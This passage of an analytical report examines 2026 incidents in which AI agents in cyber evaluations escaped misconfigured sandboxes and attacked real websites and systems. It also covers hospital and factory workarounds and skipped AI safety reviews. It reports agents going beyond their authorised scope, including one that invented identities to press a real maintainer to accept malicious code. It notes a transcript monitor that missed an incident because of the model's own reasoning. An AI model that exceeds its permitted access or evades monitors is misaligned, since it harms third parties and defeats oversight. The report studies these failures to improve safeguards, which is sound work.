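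The July review was also incomplete. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator. Anthropic seems to have made the same kind of error in the review that it was looking for, since it left out runs that only later turned out to have internet access. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

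Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it mostly just ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. If a company reviews one transcript in ten at random and catches every problem in those it reviews, it has a 1 − 0.9⁶ chance, or about 47 per cent, of finding at least one of six bad runs.

### How the connection came to be open

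Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with its contractor Irregular and to a "misconfiguration". In Reason's terms, these could be different errors. If an engineer at Irregular meant to close the connection and didn't, she made a slip or a lapse. If she thought Anthropic wanted it open, she made a mistake. Anthropic's statement that neither company knew of the misconfiguration fits a slip or lapse better. But in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers, which would do more to prevent a mistake than a slip or lapse.

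Irregular also describes its own error in one scenario. Its engineers gave the simulated company a fictional name that matched a little-known real domain. They normally check that such names don't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this one through what Irregular calls "human oversight". The model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

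Irregular says a typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations, with different settings for different experiments, and a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. An engineer who builds both connected and isolated environments at that speed could easily reuse the wrong settings, though Irregular hasn't said this happened.

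### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI had a similar incident with the same contractor's environments. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it of the incident six days earlier. OpenAI's models were also told in their prompt that they had no internet access, and one of them broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target.

Meta confirmed a case the next day, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation. Meta also said, according to The News, that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. According to the AI Incident Database's entry for *Muse Spark 1.1*,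 Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's identity or the fuller account.

An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the cases at the three developers were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which Irregular traces to a single evaluation scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular could fix a single faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if several scenarios shared a faulty network setting, it would have to check every environment it had built. The spokesperson declined to clarify whether there were other undisclosed incidents.

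One person's error at a shared contractor can affect all of its customers, but any customer can also catch the error for the others. If any of the three developers had independently tested the isolation and told Irregular what it found, the others might have avoided their incidents.

### UK AISI's decision to leave the internet on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, though no one had left a connection open by accident. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

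AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. It had also used its status as a trusted testing partner to switch off the developers' classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. AISI calls both choices standard in its cyber testing, so the engineer who enabled the connection made no error and broke no rule.

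The approval was weaker than it might seem because it was a standing default. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access. The connection also allowed more than AISI intended. OpenAI reports that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

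In a number of runs inside the approved setup, staff also misconfigured the task prompt by mistake, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. AISI thinks this contributed to agents overstepping that scope but doesn't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

An approved relaxation of network isolation needs a different check from an unnoticed gap. Reviewers of an approved relaxation have to ask whether the decision is still sound: who made it, which models it covers, what the connection is for, and when the approval expires. To find an unnoticed gap, they have to compare the actual network with the intended one. A test of isolation before each run would have stopped Irregular's exercises, but AISI's staff would have expected it to find a connection. A committee that reviewed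 approvals might have caught AISI's outdated judgement, but in Anthropic's case it would have read "no internet access" and not investigated further.

Anthropic's incidents involved both a deliberate choice to remove the safeguards and a mistaken assumption that the network was closed. The choice was reasonable only if that assumption was true, but the process did not require anyone to test it before the safeguards were removed. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised a related point in a letter questioning Meta's governance for authorising reduced guardrails during evaluations. A developer's system could refuse access to a model with reduced safeguards until the environment has passed an isolation test that day.

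### Accidental gaps and agents that search

Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But evaluators run these exercises thousands of times, so even a rare incident can become likely. If each run independently had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

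The rate also depends on how hard the agent looks for the gap and whether it has a reason to look. In two of Anthropic's July incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach its simulated target. A conventional test script that can't find its target reports an error and stops. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and a capable agent can spend that time trying every route the environment leaves open. An unresponsive target and an unsealed network would each have been harmless alone, but together they are dangerous because an agent that can't reach its target can use the open network to look elsewhere.

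This makes the task developer's case awkward for a threat model. She left the gap by accident, so past error rates are a fair guide to how often she and her colleagues will do so again. But the chance that someone finds the gap is closer to the problem of the insider who learned which changes escape review. If a contractor builds 200 environments and leaves 1 per cent of them open by mistake, two are open. It would be more prudent to assume that an agent will find and use both over thousands of runs and several generations of models. A designer who instead multiplies the two by a one in 10,000 chance of discovery will conclude that the risk is negligible.

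Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents were pursuing goals beyond the assigned exercise. It first attributed the attacks mainly to false information in its prompts, and called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The configuration error that let the models reach real companies doesn't fully explain why they attacked them.

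Newer models may be less likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the same scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results apply to real systems, and even the lower rate is far too high to rely on the model to avoid harm if the network is open.

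### Remedies for honest error

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows.

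The practices start with a network that blocks everything by default except the connection to the model. This protects well against forgetting, because an engineer who omits a step leaves the environment closed, and opening it takes an action that can leave a record. It protects less well against a wrong belief, because an engineer who thinks the customer wants internet access will open the connection on purpose. If Irregular is right that some tests need internet access, engineers will sometimes have good reason to do so. Anthropic had already set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April, but it says that work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

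Checking isolation before each run is probably the best remedy for this error, since the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Anthropic requires partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to ask the model under test to look for ways out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The check should try to reach the outside from within the environment, because a configuration file may describe a network that no longer exists. A failed check should block the run, because with turnarounds of 48 to 72 hours, a hurried engineer would be tempted to carry on after a warning. Irregular also plans to check fictional names repeatedly, since somebody may register a matching domain after the first check.

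Partners must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. This removes one of the main reasons for an agent to look for an open network, though it wouldn't close one.

Anthropic now wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions. If an engineer mistakenly leaves the connection open, "You do not have internet access" gives the model false information, while "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction. The benefit may vary by model. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, but Mythos 5 was harder to deter.

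Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its own infrastructure code before they take effect, much as Google reviews configuration like code, but Anthropic's list of practices for partners doesn't include a second person's approval of network settings. A second reviewer could catch an engineer's mistyped setting, provided the reviewer has an agreed specification to compare it with. But human reviewers also make mistakes. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the training environments in use for problems that included misconfiguration. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Human review therefore works better as an addition to the isolation test than as a replacement for it.

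If all of these fail, a monitor can still limit the damage. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape or use the internet unexpectedly, ends the task and alerts a person. In its own tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Irregular says monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks that the evaluators asked for. AISI's experience suggests that watching network traffic can still work. Its general security monitoring detected odd data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff ended the runs within about an hour.

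Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The controls should help against hurried staff too, if those staff can't switch them off.

The companies have made less progress on who is responsible for what. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible but doesn't specify which checks each company's engineers should do. Anthropic's new practices give most of the checking to the partner. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope with outside testers and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A workable division might have the contractor certify that the environment is closed and the developer run a separate test before it grants access to the model. Each company should also name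 a person who can refuse to start the run, since otherwise each may assume the other has checked.

### Evidence that it was an error

The best evidence of an honest error would be records people made before they knew of any breach. A specification agreed between Irregular and each developer would show whether they intended the network to be closed. The configuration history would show who opened the connection and when, and whether the setting had come from a copied template. Results of earlier isolation tests would show whether anyone had been warned. An engineer who saw a failed test and went ahead to meet a deadline would have committed a violation, even though the prompt and the open connection would look the same as in an honest error.

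Anthropic's prompts support the explanation that its evaluators made an error, because they stated that there was no internet access long before anybody needed an excuse. But the prompts are evidence only of what whoever wrote them believed, and someone who had opened the network deliberately could have left them in place. The problem appeared at several developers, which fits a shared setting better than an attack on one of them but doesn't rule out an insider at the contractor. Nothing in the companies' accounts points to sabotage, but those accounts come from the organisations whose staff made the errors. Asked about Irregular's account, an outside expert told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", and noted that it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs.

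Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can study what the model did, but they can't learn from it how the network came to be open. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. AISI says it also intends to arrange a METR review. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

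METR does not appear to have published findings from its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. It released a report on Anthropic's research in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation. The investigation may also reveal more about the models than about the staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active, but above all what drove the agent's behaviour and how its training and deployment produced it. To find out why the connection was open, METR would also need to see Irregular's configuration records and question the engineers who built the environments.

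## Hospital barcode scanning and machine guards: why well-meaning staff skip checks

The engineers who left the evaluation networks open in 2026 seem not to have known it, but a nurse who scans a spare copy of a patient's wristband taped to a door frame knows she should scan the one on the patient's arm. She is committing a violation rather than an error. Researchers have observed and questioned people like her in hospitals and factories, and they can explain fairly well why competent staff skip checks.

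### Getting round the scanner

A barcode medication system checks drugs at the bedside. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the electronic record of what the patient should receive. If either doesn't match, the system alerts the nurse, who can fetch the right drug or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the check when a barcode is missing or won't scan.

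In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations of nurses giving medication, shadowed nurses on their rounds, interviewed 29 of them and sat in on staff meetings. At one hospital they joined a team that listed 202 ways giving medication could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system. They also analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals. Each method found things the others missed. For example, an observer can see a wristband taped to a door frame, which doesn't show up in the logs.

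Researchers studying hospital barcode scanning found 15 types of workaround, or action that departs from the rules or from what the system's designers intended. Seven types leave out a step, such as checking the drug against the medication list. One changes the order of the steps, as when a nurse records a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven alter or add steps. Nurses stuck copies of wristband barcodes to carts, clipboards and the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. Some muted the alarm to let patients sleep. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, and some second nurses confirmed them without looking.

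Koppel and colleagues judged none of this malicious. They listed 31 probable causes, many of which had little to do with the nurse's attitude. Batteries died, carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some drug packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

In December 2005, nurses overrode the drug check in 10.3 per cent of 307,698 administrations. They overrode the patient check on 4.2 per cent of the 142,203 occasions when they gave medication. The paper's abstract describes the second figure as a share of patients, but it is a share of occasions. Some of these overrides broke no rule, because there was no barcode to scan. But when a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the door frame, the system doesn't record an override, so some of the most dangerous workarounds can't be identified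 from the logs.

The recorded reasons are not very informative either. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, nurses recorded only that the barcode wouldn't scan. They cited a slow or difficult procedure for just 35, although Koppel and colleagues link slow or difficult scanning to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Nurses may have found "won't scan" quicker to enter and easier to defend than "I was busy".

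Later research mostly supports this account of the causes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, also found trouble with missing barcodes, inflexible systems and distracting wards, though some staff said that scanning saved time compared with paper. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports that Mulac and colleagues still found widespread scanning problems that year. Its writer also recalls that the first nurse they watched using a new system defeated the check by copying and pasting a drug's label from the ordering system, because the label on the drug was smudged. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, connect workarounds with nurses' efforts to be a "good nurse".

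It is less clear how much harm workarounds do. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could cause but didn't measure how often they happened. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for a later study of that question, notes that earlier research had mainly described the workarounds.

### Guards that get in the way

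Factory workers face a similar conflict between the check and the job, but the worker who defeats a machine guard is often the person it protects. Many guards are doors with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the door opens and keeps it from starting until the door shuts. Workers defeat a guard when they make it ineffective, for instance by bridging the switch.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues wrote *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) for HVBG (now DGUV), then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. They asked 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists, what share of protective devices workers had defeated permanently or for a time. The average answer was almost 37 per cent, though safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower figure, just under a third. Nobody counted the devices, but KAN's *Machine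 safety* (2012), a newsletter article from a German body that works on safety standards, presents the overall average as the share actually defeated.

Inspectors also documented 202 defeated guards that they found or that staff showed them. This sample probably contains too many obvious cases, but it gives more detail about why workers defeated the guards. The machines weren't especially old, and 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later. Workers most often wanted to work faster or see the workpiece better. Where they had defeated the guard for automatic running or setting up, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Those workers were in much the same position as the British Rail shunters.

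DGUV repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that workers defeat guards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on the rest. This doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the first survey asked about devices in metalworking and the second about machines across many industries. In wood and metal firms, the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Asked which tasks most often lead workers to defeat guards, 63 per cent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, and 52 per cent named setting up the machine.

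### Setting up a milling machine under ISO 14119

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards. ISO (2013) titled the relevant clause "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices". The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), titles it "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The current clause starts with the design of the whole system and then lists ways to make defeat harder under "additional measures". The new title is mainly a change of emphasis, since the older edition also required reducing the motivation, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page by the interlock maker Fortress Safety.

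The standard's method for estimating the incentive comes from IFA, the German insurers' research institute. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web tool based on the method, the incentive depends on how much easier the work would be without the guard. The assessor therefore considers each task separately and should be someone who knows how the machine works. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports that users of a similar tool found the incentive could differ enormously between activities on the same machine. For example, operators may not mind a guard during production but find it intolerable during setup.

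Suppose a designer is assessing a milling machine. Before each batch, a setter has to move the cutting tool slowly to the edge of the metal part and watch for contact. Coolant has splashed the small window, so she can't see the contact with the door shut, and the machine won't move with the door open.

| Task | With the guard working | What she gains by defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a batch | Easy | A few seconds per part |
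| Setting up a new part | Very difficult, because she must keep stopping the machine to look | A clear view and 15 minutes per set-up |
| Cleaning | Easy, with the machine stopped | Nothing |

A metal tongue on the door slides into the interlock switch when the door shuts. If the setter pushes a spare tongue into the switch, the machine will run with the door open. In the inspectors' 202 cases, the bypass took about 12 minutes on average. At that speed, the setter would recover the time in a single set-up.

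The designer should first remove the reason for doing this. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, calls for operating modes in which trained staff can safely move the machine while setting it up. The designer could add a mode that allows slow movement with the door open, but only while the setter holds down a button on a handheld control. The setter can then watch the tool approach the part. The mode must not allow normal cutting speed, or she may start using it for production. The guide therefore requires designers to make misuse of such modes difficult or impossible.

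The designer then repeats the estimate. If selecting the new mode takes a minute longer than working with a defeated guard, a setter who spends 12 minutes defeating the guard recovers that time after 12 set-ups. At four set-ups a day, that takes three days, so some incentive remains. The designer could make the mode quicker to select, and should now also make the guard harder to defeat. Fixing the tongue to the door with screws that nobody can undo and supplying no spare tongue might raise the time needed to two hours. The setter would then need 120 set-ups, or 30 working days, to recover that time.

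Finally, the control system can check for signs of tampering. If the setter has changed the part six times and the switch hasn't once registered the door opening, somebody has probably tampered with the switch.

If the designer had used the special screws and left out the new mode, the setter would still have had no good way to do her job. She might have bridged the switch inside the cabinet, where a supervisor is less likely to notice.

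### The compliance budget

The time that staff spend on one control can also affect whether they follow another. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The answers depended heavily on the personal burdens and benefits of complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that compliance falls off after a certain point, and that employers should reserve employees' limited willingness to comply for the controls that matter most.

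Suppose the filter engineer will put up with 30 minutes of checks a day. Code review takes 15 minutes and logging in to various systems takes 10. If the company then adds a 10-minute form about office equipment, the total rises to 35 minutes and she has to skip something. If the form sends automatic reminders and the review doesn't, she may skip the review. A manager who considered only the form would think the extra 10 minutes harmless.

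The budget is mostly a metaphor. Nobody has shown that a typical engineer tolerates 30 minutes, and the limit probably varies with how useful she thinks each check is. Seventeen interviews are also a small basis for a general theory. But *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) gives the findings some support, though two of the three researchers also worked on the original study. It analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

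If the idea is roughly right, removing a pointless check can strengthen a useful one. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the safe option the default, so that the unsafe one takes more effort.

### A thousand times without an accident

Workers who defeat a guard usually don't get hurt, so they come to see it as less dangerous. In the 202 German cases, safety staff rated the danger at an average of 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators rated it at 2.53. The DGUV report says that after a thousand uneventful repetitions, people believe that nothing ever happens.

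Staff who skip checks may be reasoning sensibly from the evidence they have. Suppose each job with a defeated guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring the operator. After 1,000 jobs, an operator has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never having been hurt. Among 100 such operators, there will be about 10 injuries, but roughly 90 operators will have a clean record and may think the guard is unnecessary. The employer can see all 100 records, so it has much better evidence of the danger than any one operator.

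Temporary exceptions also tend to last. In more than two thirds of the German cases where workers had disabled the guard for a special task, they left it disabled during automatic running. Other workers may then assume that the guard works, and about 5 per cent of the operators didn't know that theirs had been disabled.

Managers help make defeating guards normal. The firm tolerated it in almost 60 per cent of cases, and about 14 per cent of respondents said the firm expected operators to do it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown how. Similarly, Koppel and colleagues noted that some hospital workarounds may have become accepted "best practices", which their study would no longer count as workarounds.

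In the later DGUV survey, respondents estimated that workers defeated guards on 33 per cent of machines in firms where managers tolerated it and 22.9 per cent in firms where they didn't. Accidents caused by defeated guards were also about twice as common in the tolerant firms, at 36.8 per cent against 17.9 per cent. Tolerance may well encourage workers to defeat guards, but the survey can't prove it. Small firms both tolerate defeated guards more often and have more of them, perhaps because they buy less suitable machines. Respondents who pay close attention may also notice more tolerance, more defeated guards and more accidents.

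An employer that wants to stop a violation from becoming normal should therefore respond the first time, even if nobody was hurt. It doesn't have to punish anyone. The filter engineer's manager could ask on Monday why she skipped the review, get the change reviewed, and find out whether a reviewer had been available. If he says nothing because the weekend went well, she'll reasonably conclude that the rule is optional.

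### What override rates can reveal

Well-meaning staff need a legitimate route that is nearly as fast as the workaround. Koppel and colleagues think that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than avoiding it. Override rates help identify policies that aren't easier to follow than to avoid.

In the hospital logs, 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides concerned missing or unreadable wristbands, and another 1,334 concerned dead batteries and other faulty equipment. If those reasons were accurate and didn't overlap, better wristbands and equipment could have prevented all but 1,070 of the overrides, cutting the rate from 4.2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent without any change in the nurses' attitudes. One of the hospital systems did replace the batteries in all its machines.

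False alarms also cause some overrides. If a doctor orders 40 mg and the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, the dose is correct, but the scanner may accept only the barcode for a single 40 mg tablet. A nurse who meets this every day learns to override without much thought. The alerts are still valuable, and in one later year 23,828 of them apparently led nurses at the four hospitals to change the drug or the patient. But if December 2005 was a typical month, nurses made around 450,000 overrides a year, or about 19 for every alert that changed what they did. The comparison is rough, because some overrides involved no alert, but it helps explain why a nurse might expect the next alert to be a nuisance.

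A reviewer should break the override rate down by ward, device, drug and person. If the whole ward overrides one drug's barcode, the packaging is probably at fault. If one nurse overrides ten times as often as colleagues with similar patients and equipment, somebody should talk to her, though her scanner may be faulty.

A low override rate doesn't prove that staff are complying. A ward with wristband copies on its door frames may have the lowest rate in the hospital, because nurses who scan a copy don't need an override. Auditors can look for other traces, such as two patients in distant rooms whose wristbands were scanned three seconds apart, and they can walk round the ward. They should also be careful about using the rate as a target, because if managers penalise nurses for each override, nurses can lower the rate most easily by printing more wristbands.

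Overrides should also be visible to colleagues and expire. A lamp on the milling machine could show when the guard is off, so the next operator doesn't rely on the guard. The filter's release page could show that the live version is unreviewed, and the company could restore the previous version automatically if nobody reviews the new one by Monday noon. An emergency override in software normally leaves a log entry, but the log may not help a colleague who has no reason to read it.

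How much punishment helps is less clear. Almost half of the respondents to the later German survey wanted managers to take tougher action, while Koppel and colleagues prefer coaching. Each approach may suit different people. An organisation could be lenient towards someone who logs and explains an override, and stricter towards someone who hides one despite having a workable, legitimate alternative.

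### Whether easier checks help a saboteur

A malicious insider can also use any improvement the company makes for honest staff. If the filter engineer can reach a reviewer at any hour, fill in a shorter form and work with fewer alarms, so can a colleague who wants to plant a flaw.

How much easing a check helps a saboteur depends on whether the company has made it quicker or less thorough. A more durable wristband saves the nurse time, but the computer still makes the same comparison between patient and drug. An on-call reviewer shortens the wait on Friday evening, but the saboteur still has to get her flaw past a colleague. If the company instead exempts code changes shorter than ten lines from review, honest engineers save time, but the saboteur can avoid review by keeping a harmful change under that limit.

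Reducing false alarms can weaken protection or leave it intact. If the hospital sets its system to recognise that two 20 mg tablets make 40 mg, it removes a false alarm and loses no protection. If it sets the system to ignore any dose less than 50 per cent too high, it also gets fewer alarms, but a nurse can then give 40 per cent too much without triggering one. Before relaxing a control, its designer should therefore ask what harmful action the change would newly allow. The milling machine's set-up mode is fairly safe by this test because it only permits slow movement while somebody holds the button.

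Easier checks can also make sabotage harder to hide. As with emergency overrides in software, a malicious entry is easier to spot among fewer honest ones. Better wristbands and equipment might have left the hospitals with 1,070 patient overrides to investigate that month instead of 6,035. Someone who bypasses a legitimate route that takes only five minutes also has fewer innocent explanations.

Neither Koppel and colleagues nor the German researchers studied saboteurs, so their evidence doesn't show how well barcodes or interlocks would resist sabotage. ISO 14119 covers defeat that a designer can reasonably foresee, and an older European standard, quoted in the DGUV report, addressed defeat by hand or with objects such as screws, keys and coins. A saboteur may bring better tools. A nurse who wants to poison a patient doesn't need to defeat the scanner, since she can scan the right drug and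 wristband and then inject something else. Stopping her would require a different control, such as strict checks on who takes drugs out of the store.

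## Skipped reviews at AI companies: GPT-4 in India and Grok's instructions

Nurses and machine setters mostly skip checks because the checks get in the way of their work. AI companies have published far less about why their own staff skip reviews, and outsiders usually learn of a case from a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a chatbot that starts behaving oddly. Two cases have enough public detail to examine. Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, on people in India before a safety board had approved it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain three times in 2025 why its chatbot Grok had gone wrong.

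### A safety board shared by two companies

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and planned to use its technology in products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Microsoft described the arrangement in an October 2023 policy statement. The companies had defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or before anyone builds it into another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the process dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4.

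By that description, Microsoft needed a review before putting GPT-4 into Bing, even for a trial in one country. But the statement came after the trial, and the rules may have been looser in 2022.

### What Microsoft denied and later confirmed

The claim became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, spoke to the New York Times. According to the NZ Herald's version of the story, he said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

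Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's process went back to 2021, though the process may be older than the board's name.

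The denial was plausible at the time. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious for telling a columnist that it loved him. The dispute was therefore about which model Microsoft had tested, which outsiders couldn't see. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, since Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

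Kokotajlo seems to have been right about the model. After the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam also cites the New Yorker's report that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

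For almost two years, the public had a former employee's second-hand account and the company's flat denial. A provenance record naming the model that answered Indian users on a given day could have settled the matter quickly, if Microsoft had let an independent reviewer read it. Such a record would also help an honest spokesperson. Shaw may have been repeating what colleagues told him about the older tests.

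### How OpenAI's directors found out

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, supervised the whole company. According to Madhyamam, one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the directors.

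According to the same summary, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the India test when he met the directors. Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against it. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who didn't tell their bosses, in which case Altman may have said nothing because he didn't know. His statement about the three enhancements is harder to explain that way, because he claimed to know about their approvals, though he may have misunderstood them.

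In both cases the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided. McCauley later testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him. They could have relied on him less if the safety board had sent them its decisions directly. A one-line notice reading "three requests, one approved" would have corrected the claim about GPT-4. The India test would have been harder to report this way, because the safety board didn't know about it either until Bing's behaviour revealed it.

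Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If he and Kokotajlo are right, the safety board tolerated the skipped review, much as a factory manager might tolerate a disabled safety guard on a machine.

### Who decided to run the test, and why

It is still unknown who at Microsoft decided to go ahead with GPT-4, what that person knew about the safety board's rules, and why they didn't wait. Several explanations fit the public facts.

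The skipped review could have been an error. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since 2020, so somebody may have added GPT-4 to a running test and thought of it as an update. It could also have been a violation by a product team that knew about the review but wanted user feedback before a launch. Or a senior executive may have decided that Microsoft could test what it liked, in which case Microsoft's staff would have regarded the test as authorised even though OpenAI's staff regarded it as a bypass.

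OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but only if the advice reached the person who decided to run it. An investigator would want the message containing the advice, any request for a review, and the log showing who switched the model and when.

The remedy depends on why the team skipped the review. If the team thought it was making a routine update, the companies need a rule that any change of model restarts the review. If the team was in a hurry, a quicker review for small trials would help. Neither would restrain an executive who believes the board has no say over Microsoft. To prevent that kind of bypass, OpenAI would need a technical control, such as a deployment check that blocks the model from starting without the safety board's signature. Microsoft proceeded without clearance, so no effective check of this kind can have been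 in place.

### xAI's three explanations for Grok

Grok replies to users on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Its developers steer it partly through a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Changing the prompt doesn't require retraining the model, so a release operator who can edit it can change what Grok tells everyone within minutes, much as the engineer in the earlier example could switch off a chat filter.

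In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the edit and said that an employee had made it without approval, believing it would help.

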